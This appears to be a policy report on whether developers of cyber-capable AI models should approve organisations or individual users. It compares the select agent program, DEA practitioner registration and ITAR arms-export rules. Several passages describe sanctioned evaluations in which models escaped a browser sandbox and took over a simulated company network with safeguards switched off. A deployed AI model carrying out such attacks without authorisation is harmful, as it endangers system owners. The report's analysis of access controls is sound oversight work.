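# Registering institutions or credentialing individual users for access to cyber-capable AI models

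## What is the choice between registering institutions and credentialing users?

Institutional registration and individual credentialing are two ways to control access to something that most people would use well but a few would use to do serious harm. Under institutional registration, a gatekeeper approves an organisation, which is then responsible for the people it lets in. Under individual credentialing, the gatekeeper checks and approves each user, whoever employs them. US agencies have long used mixtures of the two to control dangerous pathogens, addictive medicines and weapons exports. In 2026 the companies that build the strongest AI models faced the same choice, because some of those models had become so good at breaking into computers that the companies no longer wanted to offer every function to every customer.

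A cyber-capable model is an AI model good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws that its developer restricts some of its uses. Most ordinary work is not restricted. For example, customers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, need no special approval to review code or patch known bugs. They apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program when Claude blocks something closer to an attack, such as a penetration test, which is a break-in that the system's owner has agreed to.

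### Why developers restrict some cyber functions

Attackers and defenders need the same skills. A software flaw becomes dangerous once somebody writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of a machine, and defenders write exploits too. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, gives the everyday example of a researcher who tries to break into a server to see what an attacker could do with a flaw. An attacker can use the same methods. A request for an exploit therefore reads much the same whether the person works for the server's owner or plans to rob them. The difference is whether the person has permission, which a model usually cannot confirm from the text of a request.

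One approach is to train the general model to refuse nearly all requests for advanced security work and give approved customers a more permissive one. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the cyber model responded in testing to 95% of these requests, including ones to chain exploits together, bypass logins and gain higher privileges on a machine. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to 1.5%, so security professionals effectively need approval to use OpenAI's models for this work.

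The next month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the company's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach it. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws and build working exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a browser's sandbox (the sealed-off space in which a browser runs web pages) and executed commands on the underlying computer once the browser opened a file. OpenAI decided to release the model but to limit its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

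Outside tests mostly support the jump in ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human or AI team was responding to the intrusion, and a router set-up error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

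Evaluators disagree about the upper limit of cyber capability. The security firm Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of a successful attack on a hardened browser, though the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". The disagreement matters little for decisions about access, because a model that consistently breaks into less than fully hardened systems should already be withheld from unknown users.

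Refusing everybody would be the simplest policy, but it would also stop well-meaning researchers from using the models to find security flaws. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, in November 2026. Shao, citing OpenAI's figures, reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of the Linux flaws, 588 were previously unknown. The people who maintain Firefox and Linux would much rather hear of such flaws from a friendly researcher than discover them after an attack. So OpenAI kept the model's ability to do this work and restricted who could use it, starting with a small number of approved customers.

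### Whose account gets the function?

A developer can choose who uses a model only while it controls access to the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud partner operates, and users reach it through accounts, so the developer can turn a function on for some accounts and not others. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the internal settings that shape how the model responds, and run the model on their own computer. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that this attracts hackers to such models, and that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries. A scheme for approving users cannot restrict people who have already downloaded a model, so the choice between registering institutions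 and credentialing users applies only to hosted models.

An account may belong to one freelance researcher or to a bank with thousands of staff, and approving the bank does not settle which of its employees will use the function. Both large US developers run separate routes for the two cases. Anthropic limits an individual's approval to that individual but lets an administrator at a large customer assign access by role, while OpenAI onboards organisations and individuals through different processes. A seat is one named user's place within an organisation's approved access. Much of the argument over the two designs is about who gets to fill the seats.

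Someone other than the developer can also decide who gets access. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in late June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but objected to it as a long-term default. Yet two months earlier Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, had told CNN that the company did not believe it should be "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools" (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). OpenAI does not seem to want to decide alone or to leave the decision to the government. Whoever decides must still approve organisations, individuals or both.

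### The five jobs

"Institutional" and "individual" are rough labels, and two schemes with the same label can work quite differently. It helps to divide a scheme into the five jobs that somebody has to do in any scheme. In their pure forms, the two designs assign these jobs as follows.

| Job | Institutional registration | Individual credentialing |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies? | The organisation, once | Each user |
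| Whom does the gatekeeper check? | The organisation | Each user |
| Who decides on each user? | The organisation | The gatekeeper |
| Who bears the punishment for misuse? | The organisation | The user |
| Who reports changes? | The organisation | The user |

Suppose a bank wants all forty analysts on its security team to have access to a restricted function. If the developer only registers institutions, it handles one application and may never learn the analysts' names. If it only credentials individual users, it handles forty applications and doesn't consider the bank's good reputation in any of them.

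The applicant makes the promises, so the choice of applicant determines whom the gatekeeper can hold to them. It also determines whom the scheme excludes. A scheme that accepts only organisations shuts out freelance bug hunters and volunteer maintainers of open-source software, who have no institution to apply through, even though the scheme exists to help defensive work like theirs.

Checks on a bank and checks on one of its analysts reveal different things. The developer can confirm that the bank exists, protects its accounts properly and has a real security team, without learning that an analyst is deep in debt and angry with her manager. A check on the analyst might reveal some of that, though a records check would reveal less than people tend to assume. Checking the analyst would not reveal whether her employer lets six people share a password.

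Checking a user's background is different from deciding whether that user should have access. A background check can show that the analyst has no criminal record, but not whether she needs an exploit-writing model for her current work. Her manager can judge that need far better than a developer who has never met her. A gatekeeper that makes the decision itself still has to get information about her work, most likely from the employer whose judgement it was trying not to rely on.

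If the developer cuts off the whole bank because one analyst attacked a competitor, her thirty-nine colleagues also lose the tool. That gives the bank a strong reason to watch its staff, but also some reason not to report a small incident. Cutting off only the analyst is fair to her colleagues but gives the bank less reason to be careful. In either case, a private developer can only withdraw access and perhaps sue, whereas the law behind each of the three government regimes provides for criminal penalties.

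The duty to report changes matters because analysts resign and firms change owners after they are approved. The bank knows that an analyst is leaving as soon as she hands in her notice, but a developer that credentialed her directly may not find out for months unless somebody has a duty to report it. The analyst herself may not want to report a change that could make her lose the credential.

A scheme can split the five jobs between parties. A gatekeeper might take one application from the bank, check all forty analysts by name, and let the bank decide which of those who pass get seats. It might also punish both the analyst and the bank.

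### Three regimes that already make the choice

The select agent program, the Drug Enforcement Administration's registration system and the arms-export rules all mix the two designs in different proportions. They are useful comparisons because each controls something with lawful uses that a ban would end, and each has to deal with both organisations and the people inside them.

The select agent program controls biological agents and toxins that, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, could seriously endanger the health of people, livestock or crops, or the goods that come from animals and plants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service run it together. For agents that threaten human health, the current rule in eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments* forbids any individual or entity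 to possess, use or transfer one without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies. A lone scientist can register in principle, but the parallel agriculture rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) describes most registrants as likely to be entities, which in practice means laboratories and the institutions that own them. The program also restricts which staff a laboratory can give access to the agents. They must first pass an FBI records check, and the Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reported that it denied access to 18 individuals in 2024.

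The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) controls drugs that people may abuse, including medicines such as opioid painkillers and some stimulants. Its main concern is diversion, the passing of a controlled item from lawful to unlawful hands. The DEA registers the businesses that make, distribute and dispense these drugs, as well as individual physicians, dentists and other clinicians. A hospital can also register as an institutional practitioner. This regime is the closest of the three to individual credentialing, at least for the people who write prescriptions.

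The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control the export of weapons and other military items, and related technical data and services. The State Department administers them through its Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. Those who must register are mainly companies in the business of making or exporting items on the government's munitions list, and manufacturers must register even if they sell only within the United States. The rules also give a personal role to one kind of employee, the empowered official, who has written authority to sign the company's licence applications and independent power to refuse, even when the employer wants the shipment to go out.

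## How does the select agent program vet both the laboratory and its staff?

The select agent program combines institutional registration with individual credentialing by requiring federal approval for both the laboratory and each person with access. But the laboratory decides who needs access.

The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the process for agents that threaten human health in 42 CFR 73.7 (registration), 73.9 (the official in charge of compliance) and 73.10 (access for individual staff). The Department of Agriculture has its own versions of these rules for animal and plant diseases.

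These rules apply only to agents on an official list. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found no other overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties, so a laboratory can work with a dangerous but unlisted pathogen without a certificate. A hospital laboratory that happens to find a listed agent in a patient's sample must report it and then either register, transfer the sample to a registered laboratory or destroy the sample.

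### Registering the laboratory

The laboratory applies by sending a single form to one of the two agencies that run the program. The form describes the facility and the planned work, and lists the agents, the rooms and everyone who will have access. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, officials then review the form and inspect the site to verify the information and confirm that the laboratory complies with the rules. They issue a certificate of registration only after these checks.

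The FBI also checks records at this stage. Under the registration rule in eCFR, the laboratory must pass a security risk assessment, and so must anyone who owns or controls it. In a company, that means anyone who owns at least half of it, or who manages the select agent work or the staff with access. At a private university, only the managers count as owning or controlling it. Government agencies and public universities are exempt from the assessment of the institution and its owners, but their staff still need individual approval. Much of the check on an institution is therefore a check on the people who run it. At a public university, officials judge the institution by its paperwork and by what inspectors find in the building.

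The certificate covers one location, which may be a room, a building or a group of buildings, and names the agents and activities allowed there. It lasts at most three years. A laboratory that holds a certificate for anthrax research may not start on plague until the program approves an amendment. In 2024 the program approved 960 amendments that needed its review, nearly four per working day. Of these, 551 changed an existing work objective and 126 added a new one.

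So even a university the program trusts can't choose its own projects without approval. If an AI developer copied this rule, a bank with access to a cyber-capable model would need new permission whenever its security team took on a new kind of test. The developer would know much more about what its customers were doing, but the rule would also slow down work that security teams often need to do quickly.

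New laboratories can wait years for registration. The program had 15 applications for new registrations under review in 2024. It approved seven, applicants withdrew two, and six were still pending at the end of the year. One of the approved applications dated from 2019, and two of the pending ones dated from 2022. Applicants may have caused some of the delay by being slow to fix problems that inspectors found. The program did not report refusing any of the 15, but applicants that expect a refusal have good reason to withdraw, so one or both of the withdrawn applications might have been refused.

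At the end of 2024 the program had 230 registered entities, few enough for officials to know each of them well. Universities and colleges made up 36%, state and local government bodies 29%, companies 17%, federal bodies 13% and private non-profits 5%. The program carried out 196 inspections that year, a little under one per entity. These included visits to approve a new laboratory, renew a certificate or check on an earlier problem, so some sites received more than one and others none. Inspectors may arrive unannounced.

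As of mid-2026, the 2024 report was the latest full annual report listed in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*. A narrower summary for 2025 covers only the paperwork that follows inspections. The program counted 164 final inspection reports that year, including seven for visits made in 2024, and reports on 12 visits from December 2025 were still pending. If each visit produced one report, inspectors made about 169 visits in 2025. A lapse in government funding limited the program's operations for 43 days that autumn, which probably explains much of the drop from 196. Inspectors found two violations during the year that were serious enough to require urgent action.

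### What the Responsible Official does

Federal inspectors cannot watch a laboratory from day to day, so each registered entity must appoint one person, the Responsible Official (RO), with the authority and duty to ensure compliance. Section 73.9, as published on FindLaw, requires the RO to pass a security risk assessment, know the rules and have the authority to act on the entity's behalf. The RO must also be physically present at the site, not just available by telephone or video, to respond quickly when something goes wrong.

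The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* explains that the RO, or an approved alternate with the same powers, must be at the entity during business hours and available for emergencies at other times. The program will not approve one person as RO at two entities, so a group of universities can't share a remote consultant as their RO. However, one RO can cover several laboratories on the same campus, because the program treats the campus as one location.

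The RO's most basic job is to keep unapproved people away from the agents. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* also makes the RO responsible for keeping the laboratory's information in the program's database accurate, and for holding a drill at least once a year to test the plans for security, biosafety and incidents. The RO must ensure that every registered space is inspected each year and that any faults are documented and corrected. The laboratory's own biosafety office may carry out the inspection, but a visit from federal inspectors does not count.

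The RO needs enough power to carry out these duties. If an RO discovers that a famous professor has been letting an unapproved student handle cultures, but can only write to the dean, the professor may carry on for months. According to the program's FAQ, an entity that gives its RO too little authority "has failed in one of its primary responsibilities". This holds even if nobody has misused an agent, so a university cannot meet its obligation by appointing a powerless junior employee and ignoring her.

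Still, the RO works for the institution she is supposed to police, and Section 73.9 does not protect her from an employer who resents her decisions. The program also permits an RO to hold other responsibilities, although it advises against this, especially at institutions with large or complex select agent programs. An RO might therefore depend on the goodwill of researchers whose work she may have to stop.

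If an RO ignores a problem, staff can report it anonymously to two federal hotlines, run by the inspectors general of the health and agriculture departments. The RO must give staff the hotline numbers. The hotlines received one report about select agents in 2024 and have not received more than five in any year since 2015. So few reports could mean that laboratories are well run or that staff are reluctant to report their colleagues, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

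### What the FBI check covers

Under the U.S. Code, a registered laboratory may give access only to people it determines have "a legitimate need" to handle or use the agents. The laboratory then submits their names to the government, and each person sends the FBI the information it needs for the security risk assessment. A unit called the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group searches the records. The program then approves or refuses each person, and the laboratory must deny access to anyone the program refuses.

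The laboratory therefore chooses which staff should have access, and the government can veto any of them. This division seems sensible because the employer can better judge who needs access, as with the bank and its analyst, while the FBI can search records that the laboratory cannot see.

Under the approval rule in eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, a person has access if she possesses an agent or can gain possession of it. Someone who never touches a vial but can open the freezer unsupervised therefore needs approval. For a cyber-capable model, the closest equivalent would be an administrator who never uses the restricted function but could assign herself a seat.

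The program must refuse anyone whom federal criminal law defines as a "restricted person". In 2024 it barred 18 people on these grounds. Seven were in the United States unlawfully, six had been convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and one was under indictment for such a crime. Three were unlawful users of controlled drugs, and one had been officially found to be "a mental defective", the law's dated term.

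The program may also refuse people on weaker evidence. It can deny, limit or revoke access if a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects a person of certain crimes, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent organisation, or of being an agent of a foreign power. It can also do so whenever it considers this necessary to protect public health and safety. The program can therefore act on suspicions that never reached a court and that a private employer could not easily discover. The person may appeal the decision.

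But the assessment is an electronic records check, so it can find only what somebody has already recorded. A clean record also doesn't show that a technician knows how to handle a pathogen. The rules separately require everyone with access to have suitable education, training or experience.

For the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, the government decided that a records check was not enough. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) required laboratories to assess staff themselves before giving them access and to monitor them afterwards. In 2024, 119 of the 230 entities had registered for Tier 1 agents. At the other 111, the FBI's records check appears to be the main test of trustworthiness that federal rules require.

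Individual approval lasts at most three years, which is stricter than the statute's requirement that laboratories resubmit names at least every five years. One background check can support access at several institutions, though each institution still has to be registered. An approved person who wants to visit another registered laboratory can ask through her RO for the program to confirm her status there for a set period, and she does not need a second FBI check. At the end of 2024, the program counted 8,902 approved people but 9,225 access approvals, because some people had approval at more than one entity.

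The average is about 39 approved people per entity, close to the size of the bank's security team in the earlier example. The program's breakdown shows about 90 access approvals per federal entity and about 15 per state or local entity. An RO responsible for 15 people may know them all well, but one responsible for 90 probably depends on supervisors to tell her when something seems wrong.

### What a low rate of refusal can show

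Very few people fail the check. In 2024 the program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and barred 18 people, or roughly four for every thousand decisions. The rate is approximate because a person approved at two laboratories is counted twice among the approvals. The number barred in 2024 was typical, as the program barred between 10 and 30 people a year from 2015 to 2023.

The low rate does show that the check excludes few of the people whom laboratories put forward. Individual credentialing is often expected to shut out large numbers of legitimate users, and that has not happened here. The appeals also suggest that the FBI seldom puts somebody in the wrong category. All four people who appealed in 2024 lost, although four cases are too few to prove much.

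It's much harder to say whether the check stops dangerous people. None of the reasons for refusal in 2024 involved an attempt to misuse a pathogen. People who are in the country unlawfully or use illegal drugs may pose a greater risk than average, perhaps because someone could blackmail them, but most have no interest in spreading disease. The refusals show that the program enforces its list of restricted persons, but not that the list identifies dangerous people.

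Would-be attackers are also likely to be so rare that the refusal rate would barely change if the check missed all of them. If one applicant in 5,000 intended to steal an agent, the program would encounter less than one such person a year on average, since it makes about 4,200 decisions a year. It would report about 18 refusals whether it refused or approved that person.

The requirement keeps some people out without adding to the number of refusals. A scientist with a serious conviction may know she would fail the check and look for other work, and a laboratory may drop a doubtful candidate before it submits any names. We would therefore expect the low refusal rate if the check were an excellent deterrent, but also if it were nearly useless and almost all applicants were harmless anyway.

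Better evidence would come from what people do after approval, and the figures for 2024 are somewhat reassuring. The program received no reports of theft and nine reports of lost agents. Eight of those losses resulted from poor record-keeping, and the laboratory recovered the material in the ninth case. However, bacteria multiply, so a thief could take a trace of a culture and grow more elsewhere without removing a vial, and the laboratory might never know there was a theft to report.

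An AI developer that hosts its model could do better on this point. It could record what approved users ask the model to do and, if some later cause trouble, compare their behavior with what their original checks found.

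## How does the DEA register individual practitioners, and what role is left to hospitals?

The DEA registers doctors, dentists and other prescribers individually, but it relies on others for most of the vetting. State licensing boards decide who is fit to practise, and hospitals can take over much of the remaining work for their own staff. With this help, the DEA keeps more than 1.9 million practitioners registered, over 200 times as many people as the select agent program approves.

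### A state licence comes first

A practitioner needs permission from the state where she works before she can apply to the DEA for the federal registration required by section 822 of title 21 of the U.S. Code. Under *21 USC 823*, the Attorney General, who has delegated the job to the DEA, "shall register" practitioners whom state law authorises to dispense controlled drugs. He may refuse if registration would be "inconsistent with the public interest", and the first factor he must consider is the state licensing board's recommendation.

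This wording favours the applicant, because a doctor with state permission gets her registration unless the DEA finds a reason to refuse. By contrast, the manufacturers' clause in the U.S. Code's *Registration requirements* lets a company register to manufacture the most tightly controlled drugs only if the Attorney General determines that this is consistent with the public interest. The doctor also doesn't have to show that her work requires opioids, whereas a select agent laboratory must decide that each person has a legitimate need for access.

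Federal law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I holds drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Practitioners can register to dispense drugs in Schedules II to V, which run from strong opioids down to some cough medicines. Part 1301 of the DEA's rules, in Counsel Stack's copy, also provides for separate registrations at separate locations, so one person may hold several DEA numbers. The State of Oregon's *1st Quarter 2026 Report* (2026) notes this when it counts the state's 20,499 prescribers by DEA number. National totals may overstate the number of people for the same reason.

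The practitioner applies online and pays $888 for a three-year registration. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026) describes what happens next. A registration specialist checks that the applicant has a proper address and has answered every question about her criminal and professional history. The specialist checks the state board's website for her licence and any disciplinary action, then runs her details through one DEA database and two commercial ones. A search on her Social Security number shows whether she has surrendered an earlier registration or been under investigation. If the specialist finds something worrying, he must refer the application to a diversion investigator. Otherwise he approves it and the system generates a DEA number.

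The state licence would be the hardest part of this process for an AI developer to copy. A state medical board has usually confirmed a doctor's training before she applies to the DEA, and it can later revoke her licence. US states don't license penetration testers in that way. A developer that credentialed them individually would have to judge their competence and character itself, or rely on private certificates and employers.

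### How much checking each practitioner gets

The DEA's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* counts over 2.2 million registrants, including pharmacies and drug companies, and projects continued growth of about 3% a year. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General counted 81 specialists who review applications in July 2025. Specialists reviewed about 672,000 applications from fiscal year 2022 through 2024. At the 2025 staffing level, that would be roughly ten or eleven per specialist per working day, on top of training sessions and questions from the public. Supervisors don't usually check their work, and the auditors found no standard procedure for testing whether specialists had approved the right people.

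Most renewals get even less attention. Over the same three years, the DEA's computer system approved about 1.5 million without review by a specialist or an investigator. The DEA objected to the auditors' term "auto-approved", saying that its online process has six sections and ends with a legal warning. But the practitioner completes all six of the sections it listed, and the auditors replied that they had taken the term from the DEA's own documents. An official might look at a doctor's application only once between her registration at 30 and her retirement at 65, if all her renewals went through automatically and nobody complained about her.

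The auditors selected 300 active practitioners from ten states and found that 297 had a current state licence and three had expired ones. Eight of the 300 had arrests and medical probationary periods on their state records, but only two of those eight applications had gone to an investigator or supervisor, as the DEA's procedures require. The DEA later reviewed the other six and reported no adverse actions over their handling of controlled drugs. The auditors did not choose the 300 at random, so the rates may not hold for practitioners in general. A 2016 review by the Government Accountability Office, which the audit cites, found that 864 of 1.4 million registrants were potentially ineligible or presented a higher risk of diversion.

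Those numbers are small, probably largely because of state licensing. They don't cover doctors with a valid licence and a clean record who sell prescriptions, or facts that nobody routinely checks. Since June 2023, for example, practitioners other than vets have had to complete eight hours of training on addiction, or have equivalent qualifications, by their first application or next renewal. Applicants confirm this by ticking a box, and they have to show proof only if a DEA investigator asks for it.

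The DEA also rarely visits registrants. It carried out 1,827 scheduled investigations in fiscal year 2025, or fewer than one for every thousand registrants, compared with nearly one inspection per entity in the select agent program. The plan that the auditors examined set no number of investigations for medical practitioners, because the DEA had too few staff. It had fewer than 700 diversion investigators in April 2025, so each would have had to monitor more than 2,700 practitioners. Investigators mostly waited for complaints from patients, colleagues, pharmacists or employers. The DEA has since added some practitioners to its 2026 plan, though it did not show the auditors how it chose the number.

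The DEA relies partly on the threat of taking away a practitioner's registration, rather than on close monitoring. The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act* (2012) explains that the agency's head can suspend or revoke a physician's registration for acts that make it inconsistent with the public interest. These cases name the individual, and a DEA list of rules and orders (2026) shows decisions that October in the cases of ten practitioners, including physicians and a physician assistant. The DEA began a record 176 administrative actions against registrants in fiscal year 2025, but that was only about one for every 12,500 registrants.

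Individual credentialing can cover millions of people, but the DEA manages it with a short records check at the start and little routine contact afterwards. A developer with a few thousand approved security researchers could check and follow up on each one more thoroughly. With a few million, it would probably need a system like the DEA's, but without state boards to screen applicants first.

### Working under somebody else's registration

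Checking everyone who handles a controlled drug would be impractical, even if each check were quick. A large hospital might have to register hundreds of nurses before they could give patients morphine. Section 1301.22 of the DEA's rules (eCFR, *Exemption of agents and employees; affiliated practitioners*) avoids this by letting many people work under an employer's registration.

The broadest exception covers any agent or employee of a registrant acting in the usual course of the job. A nurse can hand out medicines on a ward without a DEA number because the hospital has one. Pharmacists work on the same basis, so DEA registration at the pharmacy counter is mostly institutional. The statute provides for registering pharmacies and expressly distinguishes them from the pharmacists who work in them.

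Practitioners who work for another practitioner get a narrower exception. A doctor employed at a colleague's clinic may give a patient a sedative there under the colleague's registration, if state law allows it, but she may not write a prescription under it. This limit makes sense because the clinic's owner can see what happens to drugs in his own building, whereas prescriptions are filled elsewhere by strangers.

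Hospitals and similar institutions may also let employed practitioners prescribe under the institution's DEA number, an arrangement the DEA adopted in *Exemption of Agents and Employees; Affiliated Practitioners* (1995). Because pharmacists outside the institution must rely on these prescriptions, the institution must be able to trace each one to a particular person.

### One resident's prescription

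A typical holder of a hospital code would be a surgical resident, a doctor still in specialist training, who works at a hospital in Washington, D.C., and has no DEA registration of her own. The district's parallel rule, *D.C. Mun. Regs. tit. 22, r. 22-B1008*, refers to interns, residents and foreign-trained physicians as the people who hold these codes.

Before a practitioner can prescribe under a hospital's DEA registration, the hospital must verify that the jurisdiction permits her to prescribe. It then authorises her to use the registration and gives her an internal code, which goes after the hospital's DEA number. In one of the federal rule's examples, a prescriber with the code A12 at a hospital numbered APO123456 uses APO123456-A12.

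A resident discharges a patient after knee surgery and prescribes a few days of oxycodone, a Schedule II opioid, using her hospital code, A12. The patient takes the prescription to a pharmacy across town, where nobody knows her. The hospital must keep a current list of codes and names and make it available at all times to other registrants and law enforcement agencies that want to verify a prescriber's authority. The pharmacist can therefore call the hospital to check that A12 belongs to the resident who signed. He also has a duty to dispense only for a legitimate medical purpose, so a valid code doesn't oblige him to fill a prescription for an absurd dose.

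The resident can use the number only within the scope of her hospital job and in the usual course of her professional practice. It doesn't cover Saturday shifts at an unrelated private clinic, or a prescription she writes for her brother as a favour. For the clinic work she would need some other authority, most simply a registration of her own.

The hospital did nearly all the work. It applied for the registration, checked the resident's permission to practise, decided that she could prescribe and put her on its list. Section 1301.22 does not require it to send her name to the DEA first, so the DEA may not know she is prescribing until it has a reason to ask. Every prescription she writes can still be traced to her and nobody else at the hospital.

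An AI developer could ask the same of the bank with forty analysts. The bank would give each analyst a code, which the developer would see with every request. The bank would keep the list of names, so the developer wouldn't need a personal file on any analyst. If someone used one of the codes to attack a competitor, the developer could suspend that code immediately and ask the bank whose it was, while the other thirty-nine analysts kept working. But the codes wouldn't reliably identify users if the bank let its list go out of date or if analysts borrowed each other's logins. The hospital system has the same weakness when it relies on paper, because a pharmacist who confirms that A12 belongs to the resident still can't be sure that she signed the prescription.

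### How electronic prescribing identifies the signer

The DEA faced this problem when it allowed electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs in 2010. *Electronic Prescriptions*, in part 1311 of the eCFR, sets out how prescribing software must confirm who is signing. The DEA doesn't require prescribers to use electronic prescriptions, though state law may be stricter. The agency issued the rules as interim rules and still described them that way in July 2023. Its list of actions from June to early November 2026 includes no final version.

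A practitioner with her own registration starts by proving her identity to a company that meets federal standards for issuing digital credentials. This step, called identity proofing, can happen in person or remotely. The DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A* explains that the remote option saves rural practitioners a trip. The company must issue the credential through two channels, such as email and post, so an impostor who has broken into her email account can't get everything he needs from it.

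The credential must combine two of three factors: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a small device separate from the computer she is using; or something she is, such as a fingerprint. A biometric system may wrongly match someone else to her at most once in a thousand comparisons. The DEA does not accept a password alone because other people can observe, guess or hack it and use it without her knowledge. Colleagues who work near her are often best placed to do that, so the second factor protects her from insiders as well as outside hackers.

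A practitioner must not let anyone else use her credential, even a trusted assistant. An assistant may type in the details of a prescription, but the practitioner must review and sign it herself, and she is responsible if the prescription breaks the rules. If she loses the device, she must tell the people who manage access within one business day of discovering the loss. If she doesn't, the DEA may hold her responsible for any prescriptions somebody writes with it.

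The credential proves a practitioner's identity, but she also needs permission to sign prescriptions. The software must link her name to a DEA number or, for our resident, to the hospital's number and her internal code. In a private practice, one person enters the permission and a DEA registrant confirms it with a separate credential, so a receptionist can't give herself permission to sign without a second person's approval.

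A hospital may do the identity proofing itself, through the credentialing office that already checks doctors before they can treat patients. The office must compare the resident in person with her government photo ID, check her state licence and confirm that the hospital has let her prescribe under its number. The DEA doesn't require hospitals to meet the technical standard for identity proofing that applies to outside companies. This seems reasonable because a hospital that employs and supervises somebody has better evidence of who she is than a company that meets her once over a video link. A hospital can also leave the proofing to one of those companies.

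The hospital must then have separate offices check identity and grant permissions. The credentialing office lists the people who may sign prescriptions, and two individuals approve the list. In the second office, one person enters the permissions and another activates them. A dishonest administrator there would have to recruit or deceive a colleague to add a false prescriber. The arrangement is weaker against convincing forged documents, because everyone after the credentialing office relies on its work.

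A developer could copy this part with few changes and without a new public body. The bank's security team would decide which analysts need seats, and two people in another department would have to act before a seat became active. The bank could check its own analysts' identities, while an outside company would check those of freelancers. As with hospitals, the developer could require a record of each check and penalise a bank that did the checks badly.

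Controls also apply when the resident prescribes. The software shows her the patient, drug, dose and quantity, and she must provide both authentication factors while those details are still on the screen. Completing that step is her legal signature. She can sign several prescriptions for one patient together, but must sign again for the next patient. Changing the required details after she signs cancels the prescription.

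The software also records who created, altered or signed each prescription and who changed anyone's permissions. It must search those records every day for signs of tampering or unauthorised access. If the people who manage access decide that an incident could have compromised the prescription records, they must report it to the DEA and the software provider within one business day. Each practitioner also gets a monthly log of the controlled drugs prescribed in her name. She is well placed to notice a false entry because she knows which patients she saw. If she discovers a prescription that she did not sign, she must report it within one business day.

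Signing each action would be much harder with a cyber-capable model. A doctor might write a few dozen prescriptions a day, but an analyst's AI agent can take thousands of steps unattended. Few analysts would use a tool that asked for a fingerprint at every step. If the developer asked only at login, it would learn who began the session but not whether she intended everything that followed. As a compromise based on the rule of one signature per patient, the developer could ask the analyst to name the system she has permission to test, sign for it with both factors, and sign again before the agent moves on to another system.

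## What does an empowered official do at a registered arms exporter?

An empowered official signs an arms exporter's applications for government permission and can refuse to sign when something looks wrong. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) therefore rely heavily on the company and one or a few of its employees. The government does not check by name everyone who handles the company's weapons or designs.

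### Registering the company

Part 122 of the ITAR, *Registration of Manufacturers and Exporters*, requires any company that makes or exports even a single military item to register with the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC). A few groups are exempt, such as people who build items solely for research, but they must still register before they can get an export licence.

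A senior officer, such as the chief executive or general counsel, signs the registration form. She must certify whether the company, its listed affiliates or any of their directors and senior officers have been charged with certain crimes. She must also disclose foreign ownership or control. The rules presume foreign control if foreigners hold at least 25% of the voting shares, unless one US person controls an equal or larger share. The certification doesn't cover the engineers who work with the company's designs. The State Department's *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2025) estimates that the form takes two hours.

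Part 122 describes registration as mainly a way for the government to learn who is in the arms business, and registering does not itself permit a company to export anything. A company must generally register before it can get a licence, which permits the export of a specific item. A registered company that ships a missile part to Japan without a licence or an exemption breaks the law.

The State Department had roughly 14,500 registrants in fiscal year 2023, according to its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), a rule that raised registration fees. The 2025 notice estimates that 15,200 people and companies file the form. Either figure may include brokers, who arrange arms deals between others and register under a separate part of the rules.

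Most registrants seem to have little to do with licensing. The department expected to decide about 26,000 applications a year, more than 22,000 of them from registrants that each receive more than five approvals. There can't be many more than 4,000 such registrants, so the other 10,000 or so submit fewer than 4,000 applications between them. Thousands of registrants therefore probably submit no applications in a typical year.

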